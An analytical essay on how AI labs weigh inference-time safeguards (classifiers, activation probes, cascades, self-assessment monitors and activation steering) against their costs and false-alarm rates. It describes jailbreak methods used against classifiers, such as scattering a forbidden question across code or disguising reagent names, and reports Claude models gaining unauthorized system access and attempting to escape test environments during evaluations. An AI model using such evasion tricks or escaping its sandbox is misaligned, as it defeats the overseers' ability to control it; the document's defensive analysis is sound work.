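# How Frontier AI Labs Should Decide Which Inference-Time Safety Interventions to Deploy

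## The decision and the safeguards it concerns

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running the trained model for customers is called inference. An inference-time intervention is a safeguard that acts while the model is answering and leaves its weights unchanged, such as a filter that stops an answer about enhancing a pathogen. Labs commonly also train models to refuse such questions, but that is a different kind of safeguard because it changes the weights.

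Many of these interventions are always-on, meaning the lab applies them to all of a product's traffic, not just to selected users or suspicious requests. A biology filter exists because of the few people who might use a model to build a weapon, but a student's question about cell division passes through it too. Every request takes a little extra computation, may be delayed, and has a small chance of being wrongly refused. In return, the interventions reduce the risk of a rare disaster, but the reduction is hard to measure because an attack that never happened leaves little evidence.

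### From request to answer

A request usually reaches the model with more text than the user typed. The company behind the product adds a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), and its software may attach earlier messages, files or search results. The software splits all of this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces activations, which are lists of numbers that hold the computation's intermediate results. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute one new token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Most products show each token as the model generates it. When a model works as an agent, some of its output is tool calls, which instruct other software to run a command or open a web page.

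A lab can intervene at four points on this path. The first is the input, before the model produces anything. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes automated checks that run on every request and cover everything the model reads, so a web page or a file can trigger a block as well as the user's words. Checking inputs alone can miss dangerous requests that look harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered fragments of a forbidden question across code and told the model to reassemble it.

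The next point is inside the model, where the lab can read or alter the activations. The one after that is the output stream, where a check can examine tokens in batches as the model produces them and cut the answer off midway. This check works better when it covers the question as well as the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get the model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, which looks harmless to a filter that checks only the answer. With agents, the lab can also hold a tool call until it passes a check.

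The last point is review after the answer. The user already has the text by then, but the reviewer can look at many exchanges together. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for signs of trouble across an account, such as an automated propaganda campaign in which each message looks ordinary. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their conversations, which makes such review difficult. In *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Kovacs (2026) describes a product for these customers that flags misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

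### The tools

A classifier is a separate model, or part of one, that scores an input, an output or a whole exchange for danger and can block it. The simplest version is an ordinary language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, notes in its report on frontier mitigations that such classifiers are easy to set up but add cost and delay with every text they check. Labs can instead train a classifier for the job, which takes longer to develop but usually costs less to run. Anthropic trains its own on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these rules mean the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemicals.

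A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations. In its basic form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Developers generally have to retrain it for each new model version. Labs can also combine checks in a cascade, where a first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to a second check that uses more. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went on to the second check.

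Activation steering changes the activations during generation, usually by adding a vector, a list of numbers chosen to push the model towards some behaviour such as refusing. A classifier leaves most answers alone and stops a few. Steering that is always on shifts every answer, so its cost is more likely to appear as a general loss of quality than as a count of wrong refusals. (Anthropic uses the term "response steering" for something else, namely adding instructions to the system prompt when a classifier suspects abuse. That changes the input and does not touch the activations directly.)

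An after-the-fact monitor examines the conversation once the model has responded. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each response, the system appends a short instruction for the same model to assess the conversation. The model outputs a judgement on whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, and a one-sentence explanation. This assessment does not affect the answer the user receives. It takes little extra computation because the processed conversation is still in memory.

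### Blocking and flagging

Blocking keeps the answer from the user or stops the model's action, while flagging marks the exchange for closer review by another classifier or a person. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses asynchronous monitoring and blocking interventions under separate headings when it describes how the company monitors its own internal use of models. The Frontier Model Forum also lists responses between blocking and flagging, including modifying the answer and ending the session.

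Fallback is a milder form of blocking. When a classifier stops a biology request to a Fable model, the conversation can switch to Opus 5, a less capable model, which answers instead. If a harmless question triggers the switch, the user gets a worse answer. The difference may be small for an everyday question, but a professional virologist may lose most of the product's value.

A flag does not deny the user an answer, so a lab can flag many more exchanges than it could block. Cascades rely on this, since the first stage only escalates and can therefore be wrong often. Flagging also has drawbacks. A dangerous user may already have received help, review takes staff time and intrudes on privacy, and someone has to receive the flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case in which nobody received flags. From May 2025 to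 April 2026, an internal setting disabled both biological blocking and logging for roughly 50,000 outside contractors who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models.

### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model

Labs use these tools to address both malicious use by people and unauthorized actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, treats these as separate problems. OpenAI relies on trained refusals, classifiers (including some that read activations) and offline abuse detection to counter malicious users. It, in addition, runs a separate system of classifiers for unauthorized actions, which check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task in progress.

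Both problems have occurred outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and others that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. No malicious user was involved. The testers had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards, and a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic has since built a classifier for its internal evaluations that looks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

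A filter on user requests would do little to prevent such incidents, because the request is legitimate and the danger lies in what the model does next. Self-assessment is a reasonable way to catch bad users, since the model has no obvious reason to protect them, but it is a weaker check on the model's own conduct. The Frontier Model Forum warns that more sophisticated models may learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning while concealing harmful intent.

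The benefit of a block also differs between misuse and unauthorized actions by an agent. A person refused by one model may get equally useful help from another, in which case the refusal prevents no harm. When an agent acts without authorization, there is no such person to switch models, so blocking the action prevents the harm unless the agent finds another way. However, inference-time safeguards probably provide a smaller share of the protection against unauthorized actions than against misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, while loss of control depends on careful training, seeing inside the model and being willing to hold it back. OpenAI likewise says its misalignment monitor does not replace a well-aligned model.

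### Why most alarms are false

Three numbers determine how a filter performs in use. The detection rate is the share of dangerous exchanges that it flags or blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags or blocks. The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are dangerous.

Take an illustrative case in which one exchange in a million is dangerous and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. In a million exchanges there is one dangerous one, which the filter will probably catch, and there are 999,999 harmless ones, of which it wrongly stops about 500. The general formula, with *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, is:

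false alarms per dangerous exchange caught = *f* × (1 − *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b*)

That comes to about 556 here. A perfect detection rate would lower it only to 500, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would lower it to 56. With the same filter, a base rate of one in ten thousand would bring it below 6.

The 0.05% is the only one of the three inputs that resembles a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues found that their system flagged that share of Anthropic's production traffic when they ran it without acting on its flags. This figure includes correct flags as well as false ones, but dangerous traffic is so rare that the overall flag rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate.

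The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous exchanges in real traffic. Labs measure it on test attacks or against another classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Those percentages don't account for dangerous conversations that both methods miss. If one exchange in a million is dangerous, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false flags for each dangerous exchange, which would be intolerable in a blocking filter. A higher rate is acceptable in a monitor because it ranks its flags for review and also looks for kinds of misuse that are presumably much more common.

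The contractor episode provides rare evidence about the base rate of misuse. Anthropic later ran a model over all 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is consistent with a very low base rate, but contractors at work are not the general public, and the review would have missed any misuse the model failed to flag. Staff also read only 30 of the transcripts from the attack exercises, although Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have been hired for that work.

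### The decision

A lab should deploy a safeguard when, compared with the next best option, the harm it averts is worth more than everything the lab and others give up for it. The harm averted is the baseline risk (the expected harm per year without the safeguard) minus the residual risk (the expected harm per year with it). The losses include computing power, time, useful answers, capability and engineers' work. Five hundred false alarms for one catch may therefore be acceptable or not, depending on how much harm the catch averts and how much is lost to the false alarms. Comparing lives with dollars requires a price for small reductions in the risk of death, which economists call the value of a statistical life.

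A lab can easily forget to compare a safeguard with the next best option. Suppose, with invented figures, that a broad filter averts harm worth $30 million a year and costs $10 million, a net gain of $20 million compared with no filter. If a narrower filter would avert $28 million of harm at a cost of $4 million, its net gain would be $24 million. Choosing the broad filter would then mean spending an extra $6 million to avert another $2 million of harm.

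Anthropic faced this kind of choice with Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. The crude filter had considerable merit compared with that delay, since users in every other field got the model sooner. By August 2026, Anthropic had a more precise classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Once the alternative to the crude filter was this classifier rather than a delay, the case for the filter largely disappeared. Anthropic defends its original choice on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic, but does not quantify either side of the tradeoff.

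### The lab's costs and society's

A lab and a government could apply this rule to the same filter and disagree, because they would count different gains and losses. The lab pays for the computation and the engineers, and it loses revenue when annoyed customers leave. In return, the filter helps protect it from lawsuits and scandal, and sometimes allows it to release a model it would otherwise have to withhold. Most people killed in a biological attack would not be the lab's customers, and it counts their safety only because of liability, regulation, reputation or conscience.

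Some of the lab's losses are not losses to society. If a refused customer subscribes to a competitor instead, the competitor gains the revenue the lab loses, and society loses only the trouble of switching. Other losses fall on customers and the public rather than the lab. When a Fable classifier stops an answer midway, Anthropic still charges for the input and the text already delivered. It also charges for certain requests that its classifiers refuse before any output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. When the classifier is wrong, the customer therefore pays for part of its mistake. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a defender fails to fix a flaw in time, the damage can spread to everyone who uses the software.

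A lab that considers only its own gains and losses can therefore err both ways. It leaves out harm to strangers, which favours too few safeguards, and part of what refused users lose, which favours filters that are too broad. Competition probably strengthens the first error, since a rival that skips an expensive check can offer a cheaper and less irritating product. Amodei (2026), who runs one of the competing companies, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. A lab's own gains and losses may predict which safeguards it will deploy, but it should also count the harm to strangers and everything refused users lose when deciding.

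## What classifiers and probes stop, and what they use

To decide whether a filter is worth deploying, a lab needs to know how many attacks it stops, how much computation it uses and how many harmless requests it refuses. Anthropic has published these figures for successive versions of one system, and Google DeepMind has published error rates for probes it developed for its Gemini models.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

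Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The developers had Claude generate many example requests and answers, both permitted and forbidden, from a constitution of written rules. They translated some of these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), and trained two classifiers on the result, one to check the user's input and one to check the model's output. When a new kind of attack appears, the developers can amend the rules and generate new training data.

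Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, in which one strategy gets a model to answer many forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single strategy to get a guarded prototype to answer ten such questions. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to be practical.

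Anthropic tested a lighter version of its classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the model's computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance.

A success rate on a fixed set of prompts is a poor guide to what a persistent person can do. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to beat than a real product in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left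 the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, a lab can investigate accounts that keep triggering the classifiers and fix weaknesses. The protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included rapid response and access controls.

### Scoring the whole exchange

Attackers beat the two separate classifiers by scattering a question across a long input or by having the model disguise its answer. These tricks also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the tricks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

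Constitutional Classifiers++, the January 2026 successor, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then scores each new batch of the answer together with the prompt, and can stop the answer midway. It uses 50% more computation than the older pair because a larger model now checks the outputs as well as the inputs.

The team measured robustness by paying people to attack each system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older pair and two in the exchange classifier, but they made about three times as many attempts on the older pair. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and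 took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### The cost of a cascade

The team next put a smaller classifier in front of the large one, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the second check. Let *c*₁ be the computation that the first check uses per exchange, *c*₂ the computation that the second uses, and *p* the share of exchanges that the first passes on. Every exchange incurs *c*₁ and a share *p* also incurs *c*₂, so:

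average cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

When *p* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, this is less than the compute needed to run the second check on everything. In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first check accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on less traffic could therefore save at most the other 23%, so the developers needed a first check that used less compute.

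The formula assumes that suspicious exchanges are of average length. If they tend to be longer, the second check uses more compute than the formula predicts, because it also has to process the earlier conversation.

A cascade can also miss attacks that the second check alone would have caught. If the first check sends 98% of dangerous exchanges to the second, and the second blocks 95% of those (both figures are illustrative), the cascade stops about 93% (0.98 × 0.95). Developers therefore make the first check oversensitive. Anthropic's team set the first check's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing.

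### The linear probe

The cheaper first check was a linear probe. After each token *t*, it uses the guarded model's activations to estimate the probability that the exchange is harmful:

probability of harm = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

ψₜ is the list of activations the team collected at that token from every layer of the model. *W* is a list of learned weights of the same length, and *W*ᵀψₜ is the weighted sum of the activations. Adding the constant *b* gives a total called the logit, which the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%.

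A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights, small by current standards, would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high score, so the team averaged the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

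The training labels caused another problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. The team reduced this penalty by weighting the error at each token according to how harmful the probe rated it:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(*z*/τ)

In this formula, *z*ₜ is the averaged logit at token *t*, the sum runs over every token the probe scores, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The harmless opening gets almost no weight, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot, as it should, because one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

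The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises. It set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. Attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time, which is lower than the small classifier's rate and close to the large one's. However, the probe flagged more of the harmless scientific requests, so scientists are the most likely to be affected by its mistakes.

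The probe and the separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic. When it passes an exchange on, the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2, or an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is −0.25, or about 44%. The classifier can outweigh a moderately confident probe, but a very confident probe still has a large effect on the combined score.

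### Four versions compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system with the three versions before it. The counts in the third column come from their descriptions of the attack exercises.

| System | Computation (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 (13 in 695,000) | 0.073% |
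| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 (2 in 226,000) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 (5 in 569,000) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 (1 in 198,000) | 0.050% |

The 3.5 is a percentage of the compute the older classifiers used, not of the guarded model's own compute. The formula for compute use gives almost the same figure. The two-stage cascade used 27.8%, and 27.8 ÷ 0.43 implies that its second check would use about 64% if it ran on all traffic. In the final system, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and 0.055 × 64 is 3.5. The cascade design accounts for only part of the savings. A newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software alone cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of three.

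Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the guarded model's computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computation. Anthropic measured refusals on Sonnet 4.5, which is in a smaller class of model than Opus, so the overhead there is probably above 1%.

The refusal figures are harder to compare. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38 was the percentage-point difference between refusal rates with and without the classifiers, based on those 19 or so conversations. In the newer paper, Anthropic's own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's 0.05% is about 32% lower than that, but higher than the rates of the two intermediate versions. The final figure also comes from a month in which the system ran silently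 on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, while the other three production rates come from the first week after each system's launch. The safest reading is that all four versions refused fewer than one request in a thousand, and that the last step mainly lowered computing cost.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it appears in the table, because the numbers of vulnerabilities are small. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the newest about 15% of the time. That estimate treats every query as an independent attempt, which is generous because participants build on what they have learned. For the last two systems, the team also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes probably made attacks easier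 to find, so the real improvement may be larger than the measured one.

No participant found a universal jailbreak in the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one in the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The team also found that software bugs around a classifier can work as jailbreaks. The Next Web described a setting that disabled biological filters for Anthropic's contractors. This was a failure of the same general kind, and a better classifier would not have prevented it.

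### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes only on exchanges of up to 20,000 tokens. Users of current models often submit far more, such as an entire codebase. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens and found that the simplest kind failed almost completely.

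Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks and read only the activations from the user's input. A basic linear probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score instead avoids this but causes false alarms, because a long prompt offers many chances for one harmless token to score highly. One such design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

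The team selected a compromise design that computes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with the basic probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the team prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test set | Basic linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
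| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

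The selected probe performs about as well overall as the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It does worst on deliberately disguised attacks. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Google DeepMind's results on cyberattacks give little support to that argument, since the selected probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as the language model did. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

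Training on very long prompts also solved the length problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and that cost would recur with each new model.

The team also built a cascade with two thresholds. It uses the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high and sends the prompts in between to the language model. This cascade made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If the uncertain prompts are of average length, the cost formula implies that the cascade sent about 2% of all prompts to the language model. Errors were lowest when it sent about 8%, though the error bars are too wide to identify the exact optimum. Google has since put probes that draw on this work into Gemini products.

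To set the alarm threshold, the team weighted the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Because these are rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, a single missed attack can still count for far more than a single false alarm. With the illustrative base rate of one dangerous request in a million, one missed attack counts as much as about 100,000 false alarms. At one in ten thousand, it counts as much as about 1,000. The same weights therefore imply very different trade-offs depending on the base rate, which nobody knows well.

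### Broader filters and other designs

Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate is for a filter that covers one group of weapons. The filters on Claude Fable 5 cover more areas. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic considers cybersecurity particularly challenging for safeguards. The error rates for Gemini show why, since both the probe and the language model flagged harmless security questions many times more often than ordinary requests.

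A broad filter can make a model less useful even on tasks the filter isn't meant to block. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter cyber safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, even though the tasks involve no cyberattacks. A refusal rate would not fully measure this loss, because a flagged task can pass to a weaker fallback model that still produces an answer. This switch also limits what an attacker gains. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the Fable system ran on the fallback model.

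Cunningham and colleagues compare their monitor with OpenAI's, which divides the work between its two stages differently. In the 2025 version, a fast classifier picked out exchanges about biology, and a second check that used more compute examined them. A first stage that looks for a topic is probably harder to evade than one that looks for signs of an attack, because the attacker has to hide the subject altogether. But it also has to pass on harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, so *p* can't fall much below the topic's share of traffic.

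It takes a large test to show that a classifier has a very low error rate. Anthropic built a nuclear weapons classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and reported a 94.8% detection rate and no false positives on hundreds of synthetic prompts. If 200 of those prompts were harmless (an illustrative number), the result would still be consistent with a true false positive rate as high as 1.5%. That is 30 times the rate of Anthropic's production system, so a lab should not use the result to predict refusals in real use.

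### Self-assessment after the answer

All the classifiers described so far work from a list of forbidden subjects. Anthropic's self-assessment covers a much wider range of misuse and catches 94% of high-priority cases, but only after the user has received the answer.

凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the system, reports that it adds under 2% to computation. The model writes only about ten tokens of coded output per assessment. Anthropic first trained it on example assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then in simulated conversations, rewarding correct labels and priorities close to the stronger model's.

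Larger models detect harmful conversations much better. In a test of four sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of them and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate. The method also works on kinds of misuse it wasn't trained on. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model still caught over 80% of fraudulent conversations. A conventional probe, which recognises only the categories in its training data, would probably do much worse.

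When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time filter, it cut the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Attackers can learn from a block which wording triggered it and keep rephrasing until something gets through, but they learn nothing from a silent flag. Because a filter's detection rate depends on how much attackers can learn from it, a lab should not assume that a monitor with a high detection rate would stop the same share of attacks if it started blocking them.

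Anthropic groups the monitor's flags by organisation each day and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety staff. In one investigation, this revealed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, it exposed a group that was using Claude to automate online romance and investment scams. The monitor did not prevent harm from answers already delivered, but it let Anthropic act against users its other tools had missed.

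O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the same model that an attacker has just manipulated into complying. A separate classifier may capture less of the conversation's context, but the attacker's prompt has not manipulated it. The high detection rates suggest that most manipulation does not carry over to the assessment. They are weaker evidence about the most skilled attackers, who may also evade the classifier that Zhang and colleagues used as a benchmark. O'Shei expects companies to keep independent controls alongside self-assessment, which makes sense when the extra check uses as little compute as a probe.

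## What activation steering changes, and what it damages

In its simplest form, activation steering needs even less computation than a probe, so its downside is almost entirely its effect on the model's answers.

### Finding a vector and adding it

A developer starts with two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same questions. The developer runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer and averages each set. The steering vector *v* is the difference between the averages:

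*v* = mean activations on honest answers − mean activations on dishonest answers

Topics and wording that are equally common in both sets cancel out. Any other consistent difference ends up in the vector, so if the honest examples are also longer, the vector will partly push towards long answers. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a widely used method, in which developers compute candidate vectors across layers and token positions and choose one.

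While the model is answering, software adds the vector to the activations *h* at each token:

*h* becomes *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. At zero nothing changes, and a negative α pushes the model towards dishonesty.

Steering requires very little computation. In Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, *h* is a list of 8,192 numbers, so steering takes 8,192 additions per token. Running the model takes about 140 billion operations per token, roughly 17 million times as many.

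The side effects can still be large because every later layer works from the altered activations, and every later token depends on the tokens before it. Strong enough steering produces activations that never occurred in training, and the model may not handle them sensibly.

### Pushing every token, some tokens or only outliers

Adding the same vector to every token treats an honest answer and a dishonest one alike. The alternative is to steer only when a condition holds. Software can check the condition by calculating the token's projection, which measures how far its activations lie along the steering direction. With *u* for the steering vector scaled to length one, the projection is:

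ρ = *u*ᵀ*h*

This is the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes, so a probe can also serve as the trigger.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tests two conditional methods. Both change a token's activation only if its projection ρ is below a boundary *m* that separates honest from dishonest examples. The target method moves the projection to a fixed value on the honest side. The mirror method reflects it across the boundary by adding 2α(*m* − ρ), where α scales the shift, so a token just below the boundary barely moves.

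Activation capping raises any projection below a floor, τ, to τ. The name is slightly confusing, since a cap usually limits something from above.

The table applies each method to three tokens. All the numbers are illustrative. Honest answers have an average projection of 3 and dishonest ones −3, and the boundary and the floor are both 0.

| | Clearly dishonest token | Token just below the boundary | Honest token |
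|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | −4 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Same push of 6 on every token | 2 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Target method, target of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mirror method, α = 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Capping | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The uniform push leaves the honest token three times as far from the boundary as the honest average, even though the token needed no correction. The middle column matters most for a public product, because most requests have little to do with honesty and their tokens may well be near the boundary.

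### What honesty steering cost

Herbster and colleagues compared uniform steering with the two conditional methods on Llama 3.3 70B. In the first experiment, a system prompt gave the model a role and a failure, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and called for either honesty or deflection. A user then asked about the failure, and another AI model scored the answers for honesty from 0 to 100. Without steering, the average was 93 when the prompt called for honesty and 24 when it called for deflection. A second experiment measured compassion towards distressed users. The unsteered scores were 81 when the prompt called for compassion and 25 when it made the model dismissive.

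The team then ran the steered model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which the unsteered model scores 82.2%. This approximates leaving steering on all the time, because the exam questions didn't call for steering.

| Method | Honesty score under the malicious prompt | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score under the malicious prompt | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
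| Uniform | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Steering only when a condition holds did not reliably protect capability. With honesty steering, the target method lowered capability scores by about 16 points, slightly more than uniform steering did. Activations from ordinary exam questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the software treated them as dishonest and moved them all the way to the target. The target was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers, though this was measured across whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens do. On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the target method caused no such loss.

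The mirror method did the least damage but also restored the least honesty, so part of its advantage could come from weaker steering. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal honesty. One result counts against the weaker-steering explanation, since the mirror method held up at every strength the team tested, while uniform steering collapsed at high strengths.

MMLU probably understates the loss, since the model only has to pick a letter. The team also had a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to everyday instructions, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. With honesty steering, the mirror method won about 42% of the comparisons and the other two methods about 9%.

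Even the mirror method's 3.3-point loss is large for an always-on safeguard. That is 330 extra wrong answers in 10,000 exam questions, whereas Anthropic's classifier refused about 5 requests in 10,000. The loss in a real product would probably be smaller, because most requests are easier than exam questions. A wrong answer and a refusal are also not equally harmful, but a user can at least see a refusal and go elsewhere.

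The methods also worked much better when they steered the prompt as well as the answer. With steering on the answer alone, honesty reached only 38 to 42. This makes it harder to switch steering on partway through a conversation, because the software would have to run the earlier text through the model again, which could take far more compute than adding the vector.

### Capping the Assistant persona

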